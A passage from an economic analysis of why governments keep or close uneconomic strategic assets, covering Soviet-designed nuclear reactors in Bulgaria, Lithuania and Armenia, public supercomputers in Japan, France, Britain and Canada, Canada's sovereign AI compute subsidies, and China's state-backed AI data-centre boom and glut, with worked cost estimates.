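Nikolov's figure looks more like the cost of building new power stations than the value of old ones. What Bulgaria lost was the surplus the reactors would have earned in the years they had left. Units 3 and 4 together had a capacity of 880 megawatts. If they had run 80% of the time, they would have produced about 6.2 million megawatt-hours a year. At a surplus of €20 per megawatt-hour, that is

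6.2 million × €20 ≈ €124 million a year

or about €1.2 billion over ten years, before any discount for delay. At a surplus of €10 it is about €620 million, close to what the EU had promised. Either side could defend its position by choosing a different electricity price, and the price of electricity in 2016 was anybody's guess in 2006.

The EU's aid kept growing and was due to reach €1,143 million for Bulgaria and €1,818 million for Lithuania by 2020. Some of it helped to replace the lost electricity until 2013, but from 2014 the programme paid only for decommissioning. Lithuania would eventually have had to dismantle Ignalina anyway, so early closure added only the cost of doing it sooner, including the loss of income that the plant could have put towards its dismantling. The European Commission (2011) acknowledged that the operators had not had time to save enough.

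The Court of Auditors found that Ignalina was €1.6 billion short of funding, but it also criticised the EU for being too generous. The EU was paying nearly all the costs of the three programmes, which gave the recipients little reason to hurry. Since 2011 the expected end of work at Ignalina had slipped by nine years, to 2038. Like the funder in the soft budget constraint, the EU could hardly refuse to pay for a half-dismantled reactor. The auditors recommended ending the special programmes after 2020 unless a country showed a clear need for more.

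### Metsamor

Armenia quickly closed its only nuclear plant and later reopened it. The two reactors at Metsamor, 30 kilometres from the capital, Yerevan, are Model 230s strengthened against earthquakes. In December 1988 an earthquake 75 kilometres away killed at least 25,000 people. It did not damage the plant, but thousands of demonstrators demanded its closure, and the authorities shut both reactors in 1989.

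Armenia was then still part of the Soviet Union and could draw on its neighbours for energy. Independence and a war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh made this harder. Azerbaijan and Turkey imposed a blockade, and severe energy shortages followed, according to Caucasus Watch's *Armenia’s Nuclear Facility*. The government decided in 1993 to restart the newer reactor and did so in 1995. The work cost about $42 million, much of it Russian aid, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). That was very little for a reactor that later supplied more than a third of the country's electricity.

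In 1999 Armenia agreed with the EU to close its nuclear plant early if it had replacement capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*. Nobody had met that condition, but AVİM, a Turkish research institute, accuses Armenia of breaking a promise to close the plant by 2004. The EU offered €100 million, while Armenia's trade minister said that safe closure and a new source of cheap energy could cost as much as $1 billion. The plant produced 36% of Armenia's electricity in 2003 (Bellona, 2004).

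The EU renewed its offer in June 2005. The US Embassy in Yerevan's *Cable 05YEREVAN1096* (2005), which was later leaked, records the energy minister's answer that Armenia would close the reactor early only if donors supplied a replacement that neither reduced its energy security nor raised prices dramatically. By then the conflict with Azerbaijan had given the government good reason to be genuinely concerned about energy security.

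In 2015 Armenia accepted a Russian grant of $30 million and a loan of $270 million to extend the life of its reactor, though the two countries disagreed over terms and Russia did not pay the last part. Radiation makes the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, so in 2021 engineers heated the vessel to 475 °C for 150 hours and let it cool slowly. This restored it to 85% of its original condition. An IAEA team found in October 2025 that the plant had made clear progress since earlier visits.

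Armenia has since paid for more of the work itself. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan said in November 2026 that the government had allocated $160 million to run the reactor until 2036, according to 1news.az's *Pashinyan*. Horizon's *Armenia’s nuclear power plant to remain operational until at least 2035* (2026) reports that the infrastructure minister has said it will operate until at least 2035. It could run until 2046, but the head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, warned that the ten years after 2036 would need hundreds of millions of dollars and might double the price of electricity, according to Kommersant's *«Росатом» готов продлить работу армянской АЭС до 2046 года*.

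This reactor has strategic value because it protects Armenia against a blockade by its neighbours. A year's nuclear fuel is compact enough to arrive by air, whereas gas needs a pipeline. The reactor gives much less protection against Russia, which supplies all the nuclear fuel and 85% of the gas, according to PISM, a Polish research institute.

Pashinyan has used both economic and security arguments about a replacement reactor. In September 2026 his office said the choice would be exclusively economic (World Nuclear News, *Armenia to make new nuclear decision 'in near future'*, 2026). In November he called a new reactor the only way to ensure the country's security. The two statements are compatible if Armenia wants a reactor for security and chooses which one to buy based on cost.

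### Why three plants closed and one did not

| Plant | Share of national electricity | Western money | Other inducement | Time from the G-7 programme of 1992 to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 5% (1995) | $498 million in grants and $1,809 million in loans, as listed in 1995 | Credits for fuel imports | 8 years |
| Ignalina | 83% (all nuclear power, 1997) | €1,818 million by 2020 | EU membership | 12 and 17 years |
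| Kozloduy 1–4 | Over 40% (including two newer units, 2006) | €1,143 million by 2020 | EU membership | 10 and 14 years |
| Metsamor | 36% (2003), 31% (2024) | €100 million offered | None comparable | Still running |

A country's dependence on a plant does not predict whether it will close it. Lithuania relied on Ignalina far more than Armenia relied on Metsamor, but Lithuania closed its plant. In 2000, officials from five European countries and the IAEA thought quick closure was unrealistic because the owners needed the electricity. Closure was slow, as they expected, but all the highest-risk reactors in Ukraine, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia had closed by the end of 2009. Access to other electricity supplies seems to matter more than the plant's share of a country's electricity. Lithuania could import power from several neighbours, while two of Armenia's four borders were closed.

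Payment alone has a poor record of closing reactors. The grants of the 1990s did not close any in Lithuania or Bulgaria. The EU offered Armenia about €245,000 per megawatt of capacity, compared with roughly €650,000 for Kozloduy in Bulgaria and €606,000 for Ignalina in Lithuania, although those larger totals built up over two decades and included dismantling. At Kozloduy's rate, Armenia would have received about €265 million, still around a quarter of what it said it needed. The EU might have got Metsamor closed by building a gas-fired power station and guaranteeing its fuel supply, but with two of Armenia's borders closed, it is hard to see how the EU could have made that guarantee credible.

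The prospect of EU membership succeeded where grants had failed, although it did not convince the owners that their reactors were dangerous. Bulgaria never accepted that units 3 and 4 were unsafe. In terms of the continuation rule, the EU barely changed Bulgaria's estimate of D but gave it other strong reasons to close the units. A state that runs AI computing at a loss would give up less by closing it than Bulgaria did, so a smaller inducement might be enough, unless the state believed that only its own computers protected it from a rival.

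Public fear at home led to closure much faster than pressure from abroad. Armenians got Metsamor closed within months of the earthquake because their government had to answer to the people at risk. After a few winters without heat or light, the same public was ready to accept the reactor again, although its faults had not changed. Turkey, whose border is 16 kilometres from the plant, wanted it closed but had helped to create the shortage that led to its reopening.

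## Public supercomputers in Japan, France, Britain and Canada

A public research supercomputer earns almost nothing because most of the scientists who use it do not pay for computing time, whereas even the worst Soviet-designed reactors earned money by selling electricity. Its R in the continuation rule is therefore close to zero from the first day, so it is always uneconomic by the definition used here. It can still be worth buying, but its sponsors cannot point to revenue when a finance ministry is looking for savings.

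Only part of a public supercomputer's value is strategic. A country that needs climate models or drug simulations can buy a foreign machine or rent time on one. It pays for strategic value only when it spends extra to keep the computer under its own control or to have its own companies design it.

### Why Japan had to be first

In 2009 RIKEN, a Japanese state research institute, was running a project to build a supercomputer in Kobe that would cost more than ¥110 billion. Its makers later called the machine K, after *kei*, the Japanese word for ten quadrillion, the number of calculations it was meant to do each second. In May 2009 two of the three manufacturers, NEC and Hitachi, withdrew to save money and left Fujitsu to finish it. In August the Democratic Party of Japan won an election after promising to cut waste, and in the autumn it began examining spending programmes one by one in public.

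The panel reviewed the supercomputer on 13 November. The science ministry had asked for about ¥26.8 billion for the following year. Renho, a member of parliament for the ruling party, asked why Japan had to be first in the world and what was wrong with being second. She was told, in part, that being first would give the public a dream. The panel recommended a cut close to a freeze.

Twelve days later, four Nobel laureates and a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal protested at the University of Tokyo. One of the laureates, Ryoji Noyori, was president of RIKEN, so he was defending his own institute as well as Japanese science. In December the government restored about ¥22.8 billion, 15% less than the ministry had requested.

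K took first place in the world ranking in June 2011 and kept it that November. In June 2012, three months before K opened fully to researchers, an American machine for nuclear weapons research overtook it. Japan therefore held first place only while it was preparing K for general use. This makes Renho's question look better than it did at the time, especially since a simulation gives the same answer on the world's second-fastest computer. But K also did well by other measures, and it led a separate ranking for searching large networks of data almost until it shut down in 2019.

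Ministers could have restored the budget for reasons other than attachment to past spending. Fujitsu had already designed the processor and builders were at work in Kobe, so the remaining cost was well below the original one. Cancelling would also have ended the country's main effort to design supercomputer processors. The later decisions to replace K are better evidence of Japan's motives, because reluctance to abandon K would not explain them. Japan paid for a successor, Fugaku, which led the ranking from 2020 until 2022, and it plans another machine for about 2030.

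With each generation, though, Japan made less of the computer itself. Fujitsu designed and manufactured K's processors in Japan. It also designed Fugaku's, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made them. For the next machine, RIKEN chose Fujitsu to design the main processor and Nvidia, an American company, to supply the accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Japan evidently still wants a leading supercomputer but no longer insists on making every important part.

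### France's long attachment to Bull

In the mid-1960s the American government held up the sale of powerful Control Data computers to the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, because they would have helped it develop a hydrogen bomb. General Electric had meanwhile taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, and merged several small manufacturers into a new company, CII.

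CII did not address the danger very well. It concentrated on medium-sized computers for offices and laboratories rather than the very large machines that Washington had withheld, and it built its first big model under licence from a Californian firm. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, less than two years after CII was founded, so the Plan Calcul can't have contributed much to the bomb.

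CII depended on subsidies and public orders and could not compete with IBM. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European venture, but two years later the government of a new president, Giscard d'Estaing, pulled out and merged CII with the partly American Honeywell-Bull. The state still supported the merged company with large subsidies and guaranteed orders. A Socialist government nationalised Bull in 1982. Bull lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990 alone, and the state sold it off in stages during the following decade.

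France supported Bull for thirty years under presidents of the left and right, so one minister's pride cannot explain it. The record is consistent with Bull having strategic value, but also with a soft budget constraint, since its managers had every reason to expect another rescue. Jobs mattered too, particularly at the factory in Angers.

The French state's latest purchase, the computer maker Bull, has a clearer purpose. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and now relies on simulation to check that its warheads will work. The CEA has run those simulations on Bull machines since the mid-2000s. Atos, a French technology company, bought Bull in 2014 for about €620 million and later fell deep into debt. In 2024 the government obtained a special share in Bull, which gave it some power to block a sale to an unsuitable buyer. The best argument for also buying the business is that a special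 share cannot stop an owner from going bankrupt or laying off engineers.

In November 2024 the French state offered €500 million for Atos's advanced computing business, or up to €625 million if the business met profit targets. The agreement the two sides signed in July 2025 lowered the price to at most €404 million, about a quarter of which depended on future profits. They expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2026. The price was roughly half the business's annual sales of about €800 million, which suggests modest profits or a seller with few other options.

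France will own the company that designs, assembles and maintains the machines and knows what the weapons laboratory does with them, but it will depend on American companies for the processors. One of the CEA's newest supercomputers for defence work runs on Nvidia chips, and a large civilian one planned for a nearby site will use chips from AMD. If the United States repeated its 1960s embargo, France could keep its present machines running but could not build the next one to the same design.

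### Edinburgh, cancelled and restored

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for an exascale computer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second, and promised £800 million for it. Labour won the election of July 2024 and shelved the project a month later, along with £500 million for AI computing, saying that the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside. The University of Edinburgh had by then spent £31 million preparing a building.

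In June 2025 the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, stressing its benefits for medicine, climate research and economic growth. Scientists had made the same case when ministers cancelled the first version. Since then, the Treasury had rewritten its borrowing rules in October 2024, which made it easier to fund investment, and the government had adopted a plan in January 2025 to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The looser rules probably mattered at least as much as any new view of the computer's value.

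Stopping in 2024 was cheap, because almost the entire cost was still to come. The pause may even have saved money. If the cost of computing halves every two years, as in the example of the chip reserve, a pound buys a third more computing after a ten-month delay:

2^(10/24) ≈ 1.33

If prices fell as assumed, £750 million in 2025 would buy about 25% more than £800 million in 2024. But researchers lost most of a year, and the shortage of AI chips and memory since then has made falling prices a less safe assumption.

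In both Britain and Japan, a new government attacked its predecessor's computer and then paid for one within a year. Neither computer had a commercial case, and no minister was protecting his own earlier decision. It helped that scientists were organised and that the sums were small for a national budget. A £750 million machine that lasted six years would cost about £125 million a year before electricity and staff.

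### What Canada has promised

Canada is still expanding its programmes, so it has not yet had to decide whether to keep an uneconomic one running. The Government of Canada (2025) divided most of its C$2 billion compute strategy into three parts: up to C$705 million for a public supercomputer, up to C$700 million for data centres and up to C$300 million to help small companies buy computing time. It gave priority to data centres that could show a high return on public investment, which is a commercial criterion.

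The supercomputer has since become more expensive, or at least is now described more broadly. In April 2026 the government invited applications for up to C$890 million to design, build and run it over seven years, according to Mondaq's *Canada Launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). Companies can take part only as partners of other organisations, and Canadians must own the facility or have legally enforceable control of it throughout its life. The *Program guide* from ISED, the federal innovation ministry, defines sovereign computing as located and governed in Canada. That definition does not require a Canadian chip, though applicants must explain how they will include Canadian technology.

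In its budget of 5 November 2026, the federal government made a larger promise to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of domestic computing. Data centres are usually measured by the electricity they can draw, and Canada had only about 300 megawatts of AI capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate in BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). The government plans to use backstops, which are promises to cover a private borrower's losses or debts, and offtake agreements, in which it commits to buying the computing in advance.

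The Canadian government wants to solve a credit problem. A developer needs a loan to build a data centre, and the lender wants to see long contracts with customers who are certain to pay. A large American technology company can sign such a contract, but a start-up with two years' cash cannot, so it gets no capacity even if it is willing to pay the going price. Under an offtake agreement, the government signs the long contract itself and resells the computing to smaller firms. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, confirmed this in BetaKit's *Q&A* but said that he and his colleagues had not chosen the exact instruments.

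Canada's programme is not yet uneconomic. Ali Asaria, who runs a Canadian AI company, told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price", so the government might resell everything it buys without a loss. But it takes on the risk that demand will fall. Suppose it agrees to pay 100 a year for ten years and the market price drops to 40 after the third year. It would lose 60 a year for the remaining seven years, or 420 in total, because the contract would require it to keep paying.

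Bell Canada's project in Saskatchewan gives an idea of the scale. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the budget, puts it at C$52.5 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, and at that rate 500 megawatts would cost about C$22 billion. If the government guaranteed the whole amount, and there were a 10% chance of a slump that wiped out half its value, the expected loss would be

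0.10 × 0.50 × C$22 billion = C$1.1 billion.

Guaranteeing a smaller part would cost proportionately less, but the loss would still come all at once, probably during a wider slump in technology, when tax revenue was also low. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the compute strategy, thought 500 megawatts a reasonable target because it might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The guarantee depends on this forecast of revenue.

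Official statements make it fairly clear that Canada's motives are mixed. The June 2026 national strategy aimed to reduce reliance on foreign AI firms, but also to keep promising companies' headquarters in Canada and share in their profits, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* (2026). The budget includes forecasts of 4,500 jobs from Bell's project and at least 1,000 from a public investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that trains AI models. The government will not publish the terms of the Cohere investment. That may be normal for a private company, but it prevents the usual check of an investment against its forecast revenue. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators worried more generally about the government "making discretionary calls like this".

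### The price of buying Canadian

The AI Compute Access Fund pays part of a small company's bill for cloud computing, on projects costing between C$100,000 and C$5 million. Under the original rules in ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), the fund covered two-thirds of the bill for Canadian computing and half for foreign computing, with support for foreign computing to end in April 2027. To count as Canadian, a provider needed little more than to be incorporated in Canada and keep its machines there, so an American cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary and data centre qualified for the higher rate.

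On 26 November 2026 the government enlarged the fund from C$300 million to C$1 billion and changed the rates. It will now pay up to 80% of costs when the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% otherwise, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*. Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, reports that the lower rate is for other providers based in Canada. If so, a start-up with a C$3 million bill from an American company's Canadian data centre will pay C$1.5 million of it instead of C$1 million. If it switches to a Canadian-owned provider, it will pay C$600,000.

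At equal prices, the preference costs the government 30 cents for every dollar of computing. If companies spend all of the new C$700 million with Canadian-owned providers, it will support bills of C$875 million at the 80% rate. At 50%, the government could have supported the same bills for C$437.5 million, so the preference accounts for C$262.5 million. Most of that money goes from taxpayers to Canadian start-ups, so it is not a loss to the country.

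The real waste begins if Canadian computing is more expensive. A company that pays 20% of a Canadian bill or 50% of a foreign one will be indifferent when

0.2 × Canadian price = 0.5 × foreign price,

which means that a Canadian provider can charge up to two and a half times as much without losing the customer. For computing that a foreign-owned provider sells for C$1 million, the government would pay C$500,000. If the Canadian provider charged C$2.5 million, the company would still pay C$500,000 and the government would pay C$2 million, four times as much for the same work. Under the old rates the limit was one and a half times, and only in comparison with computing outside Canada.

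Prices are unlikely to go that far, because Canadian providers compete with one another and a start-up that hopes to outgrow the subsidy will not want to depend on an overpriced supplier. A premium of 20% is more plausible. At that premium, C$875 million of Canadian bills would buy what C$729 million buys elsewhere, and the country would be paying C$146 million for Canadian ownership. Computing capacity is also scarce, and until more is built, some of the subsidy to buyers may raise prices and go to the owners of existing data centres.

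Solomon told BetaKit that the government had expected a couple of hundred applicants to the fund and received 1,500 requests, though offers to pay most of a bill are usually popular. By late November the fund had promised C$118 million to 89 companies. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* reports that when the first awards were announced in May, Solomon gave the fund two aims, access for innovative firms and "secondarily to make sure they're using Canadian". The November rates put much more weight on the second. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose as creating demand for local providers, which is as much industrial policy as security.

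### Running a model and training one

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that most states can afford to control how AI models run but not to train models that match the best. Their argument offers a way to judge all these purchases. They wrote the August paper after the US government abruptly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models that June.

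Their case against training rests on how fast the cost rises. The hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run have become about 3.5 times as expensive each year since 2020, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate a state that could match the leaders for $100 million would need

$100 million × 3.5³ ≈ $4.3 billion

three years later. Even at the slower average since 2016, 2.4 times a year, it would need $1.4 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski allow that growth may be slowing as power, capital and data run short. They also put a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal size for such work in 2026, at $3–5 billion. Britain's £750 million is about $1 billion, so the whole Edinburgh budget would buy between a fifth and a third of one.

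A state that is content to stay behind has a much easier task. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "a determined state can always build last year's model". Better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $50 million to train would cost a little over $2 million three years later.

Running models is cheaper still. They estimate that computers on which a government can run AI for its own sensitive work cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to a national language costs single-digit millions. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but frontier training costs so much more that errors of a factor of two or three would not change the argument.

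Last year's model may not be good enough, particularly against an attacker who has this year's. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, against a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a trailing capability is "a floor, not parity". But much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, does not need the best model, and a trailing one would probably meet most of the needs of a tax office or a hospital.

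Public supercomputers have been compared with satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems because the United States could switch off GPS. Europe's spending shows that even allies will pay for their own system when they cannot rule out losing access to someone else's. The comparison is less encouraging for frontier AI, because a navigation satellite remains useful for years after a rival launches a better one, whereas a state that wants to match the best models has to keep paying to catch up.

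A World Economic Forum and Bain paper, described in Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026), also supports restraint. It found that the United States and China receive about 65% of global investment in AI, and recommended that smaller economies spend selectively and work with reliable partners. At the same meeting, Jensen Huang said that every country should build its own AI infrastructure, though he has a commercial interest as the head of Nvidia, which would sell most of them the chips for it.

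### Which dependence remains

The same purchase can remove one kind of dependence and leave another untouched.

| Purchase | What the state or its companies control | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| K computer | Design and manufacture of the processor | Relatively little in the processor |
| Japan's next machine | Design of the main processor, the site and who uses it | Nvidia's accelerators |
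| Atos's supercomputer business | Design of the system, assembly, maintenance and secrecy | American processors |
| Edinburgh | The site and who uses it | Very probably the processors |
| Canada's 80% subsidy | Ownership of the provider and the law it obeys | The chips |
| A stored open-weight model and the computers to run it | Use of that model at its present standard | Replacement chips and newer models |

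Canadian ownership would not by itself have helped in June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who used the Anthropic models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to the supplier of the model. A Canadian data centre protects against such an order only if it also holds a model that nobody abroad can withdraw. This is a better strategic argument for investing in Cohere, or for keeping copies of good open-weight models, than for locating data centres in Canada.

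A foreign government can cut off access to a model overnight, but a ban on new chip sales does not stop the chips already installed, which may last about five more years. A state with its own computers and its own copy of a model therefore has years to find another supplier, while a customer of a foreign service might have no warning. Most of the money can buy only this limited independence, which is not expensive at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

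To go further, a state has to make its own chips. Japan did so for the K computer, and China now requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, but most middle-sized states are moving the other way. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, in which about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and foreign chipmaking machines. A fully domestic supply would cost Canada or Britain far more than either has so far offered to pay.

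## China's state-backed AI data centres

China has been through a boom and a glut in AI computing. In early 2025, many of its newest data centres had few customers and looked like a clear case of an uneconomic AI compute programme. But by September 2026, someone offering 100,000 yuan a month to rent a server with eight Nvidia chips could not find one.

The central government has tried to stop provinces from building data centres that nobody uses. It has also told state-funded centres to use Chinese AI chips, which are generally worse than Nvidia's, and held up imports that Chinese companies want. Preventing unused data centres would save money, while favouring Chinese chips raises costs, so comparing the two policies helps to work out the government's motives.

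### Who builds and who pays

Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing in early 2022. Most computing customers are in the crowded east, but land and electricity are cheaper in the west, so the programme encouraged companies to build data centres there and send the work over fibre-optic cables. UDN's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高* lists its eight hubs. Four serve large populations, including those around Beijing and Shanghai, and the other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The western hubs were meant to take energy-intensive jobs that can wait, and the eastern hubs those that need an instant answer.

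Solar power costs as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. But electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI server. Suppose a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts day and night, or 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month. At those prices, moving it west saves

7,300 × (0.43 − 0.19) ≈ 1,750 yuan a month.

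In September 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips rented for an average of 82,500 yuan a month around Shanghai, according to *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, SMM's report on a Chinese price index. The saving is about 2% of that rent, and a slow connection could easily cost the customer more. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that building in remote western provinces had no economic justification in the first place (Malay Mail, 2025).

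Local governments paid for part of the boom with subsidies, tax breaks, cheap rent and vouchers for computing time. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in the far western region of Xinjiang.

The three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, pay for much more. They own about a third of the country's data-centre capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). China Unicom planned to spend over 17.5 billion yuan on computing in 2026, 35% of its investment budget (Xinhua, *企业深化产业布局 算力网有望拉动4万亿元投资*, 2026). China Telecom's share was 37% in the first half of the year, according to a digest of brokers' research (CFi.CN, *算力网加速统一调度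 万亿投资激活全链协同*, 2026).

Private companies now spend more than either. Tencent alone invested 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, over twice what Reuters found in the procurement documents for all of 2024, though those documents would not show tax breaks or cheap land. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. Much of what looks like a state programme therefore consists of private companies renting capacity from the state.

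### The boom and the empty halls

China's property market was in trouble when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and local officials needed a new source of growth. Developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023, and at least 150 were operating by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. The central government encouraged the projects through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which urged more AI computing and set targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

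MIT Technology Review (2025) described a property contractor, Xiao Li, who switched to managing data-centre projects in 2023. At the height of the boom, traders he knew boasted about shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, and a single H100 could sell for up to 200,000 yuan on the black market.

The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips then fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Many of the builders had little experience, and middlemen had inflated the forecasts to win subsidies. The builders had also planned for companies training large models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a strong model that was cheap to train, which made others reconsider how much hardware they needed. Demand was also moving towards inference, the running of trained models. Remote sites are less suitable for inference because users are waiting for an answer.

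The fall in rents did less damage than the lack of customers. Eight H100s at the peak price cost 1.6 million yuan. At 180,000 yuan a month they earn that back in about nine months, and at 75,000 in 21 months, before electricity, networking and the building. But if the owner can rent the server out only a quarter of the time, it takes

1,600,000 / (75,000 × 0.25) ≈ 85 months,

or seven years, by which time the chips would probably be obsolete. Some operators switched everything off because the little rent they received would not cover electricity and maintenance. Under the continuation rule they were right to, whatever the halls had cost.

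### What "80% unused" measures

The best-known figure from the glut is that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces it to the MIT Technology Review report, which took it from Chinese news outlets. The figure is an upper limit and applies only to newly built capacity, though people often quote it as a national average.

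Four months later, four sources gave Reuters a similar figure, putting utilisation, the share of installed computing capacity in use, at around 20 to 30%. This supports the earlier figure, unless the sources had read it in the news. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) quoted a state research institute's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their central processors' capacity, but this is weak evidence about AI data centres because most AI work runs on other chips.

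Part of the confusion is over what counts as use. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguished three measures in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*: how much of the equipment is installed in racks, how much of that a customer has taken, and how much of the time it does productive work. Suppose a centre has installed 60% of the servers it has room for, has rented out 70% of those, and its customers keep them busy half the time. The share of its potential in productive use is

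0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 21%.

The owner's claim of 70% utilisation and a critic's claim that the same centre is 79% unused can both be true. Sources also differ on the government's target. The Strategist describes it as a utilisation rate of at least 60%, while Sixth Tone reports that the state planning agency wants at least 60% of data centres online by the end of the year.

### What changed in 2026

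Rents around Beijing for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan a month in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). This is another digest of brokers' research, and it recommends shares in companies that rent out servers, so its figures need support. SMM also reported rising prices, with a customer offering 90,000 yuan a month for H100 servers in September, 19,000 more than in a similar request in July. Rents were still only about half their peak.

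The industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in mid-2026, 177% more than a year earlier. (One exaflop is the speed of the planned Edinburgh computer.) Rents rose even though capacity nearly tripled, so demand must have grown faster than supply. This is more convincing evidence than the official counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, because the counts do not agree. The head of the National Data Administration said that daily use had passed 500 trillion by the end of June, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán*, but the brokers' digest gave 175 trillion in December.

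Some of the empty centres filled up. An executive at Sugon, which runs a large state-backed computing site in Zhengzhou, claimed that sharing work between sites had raised utilisation across the network from under 50% to full, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), though he was describing his own company's product. Everlyn and colleagues, who track more than 1,000 facilities, found in September that vacancy was still high even though AI companies were short of capacity.

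Some Chinese data centres can be in demand while others sit unused, because older halls are often unsuited to AI. The industry began by renting small amounts of space to many customers, and its racks were not designed for AI servers. SMM reported that high-power racks in north China supplied 7 or 10 kilowatts, while a newer site in the south offered up to 20 with liquid cooling. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* cites a ministry newspaper's complaint in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computers. An owner with H100s near a large city has good reason to stay open for now, but a desert hall full of ordinary servers may never be used.

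It would therefore be wrong to call Chinese AI compute as a whole uneconomic in 2026, though it may become so again. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested a combined $20 billion in the second quarter, and for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they took in. They are betting mostly their own money on revenue that has yet to arrive.

### How Beijing restrained the provinces

Early in 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, began a nationwide review of data centres. It examined projects planned after 20 March more strictly and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted to require each new project to have a buyer under contract for its computing and meet a minimum utilisation rate, though Reuters' source gave no details of the thresholds.

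According to The Strategist, the government later restated that every data centre should reach at least 60% utilisation. It also ruled out new large centres in cities where existing ones ran below 50%. President Xi Jinping publicly criticised local officials that year, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Requiring a purchase contract is sensible because it makes the developer find a customer before spending the money. It also guards against the soft budget constraint, because a funder who insists on a contract at the start is less likely to face a request for more money to finish a half-built hall. However, the customer may be another part of the state. A project manager told Reuters that investors had built without studying demand because they expected governments and state-owned firms to buy. A state-owned firm could sign the contract and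 leave the servers idle. Developers could also get around a minimum utilisation rate, for example by giving computing time away.

Local governments had started to lose interest before the review began. Developers or officials cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and over 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, most of which came before the NDRC acted. It is hard to say how many projects would have been cancelled without the review.

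The other part of the response was to find customers for existing capacity. The industry ministry and the three carriers began work on a national platform that would connect data centres and sell their spare capacity, with standard connections across the country by 2028. Customers would specify how much computing they needed, and the platform would choose the site. Reuters' sources saw two technical obstacles. Many western centres had missed the programme's target of keeping delays to 20 milliseconds or less, and software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on Huawei's. By July 2026 the national monitoring and scheduling system was connected to about 70% of AI computing, according to Xinhua, though the brokers' digest put it at about 60% in November. Neither figure measures how much of the connected capacity was sold.

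People in the industry expected the government to take over failing centres and give them to better operators. This can keep useful equipment running and still give future developers a reason to be careful, provided the original owner loses its money and the new one pays only what the servers can earn. Compensating the original owner in full would encourage developers to overbuild again.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

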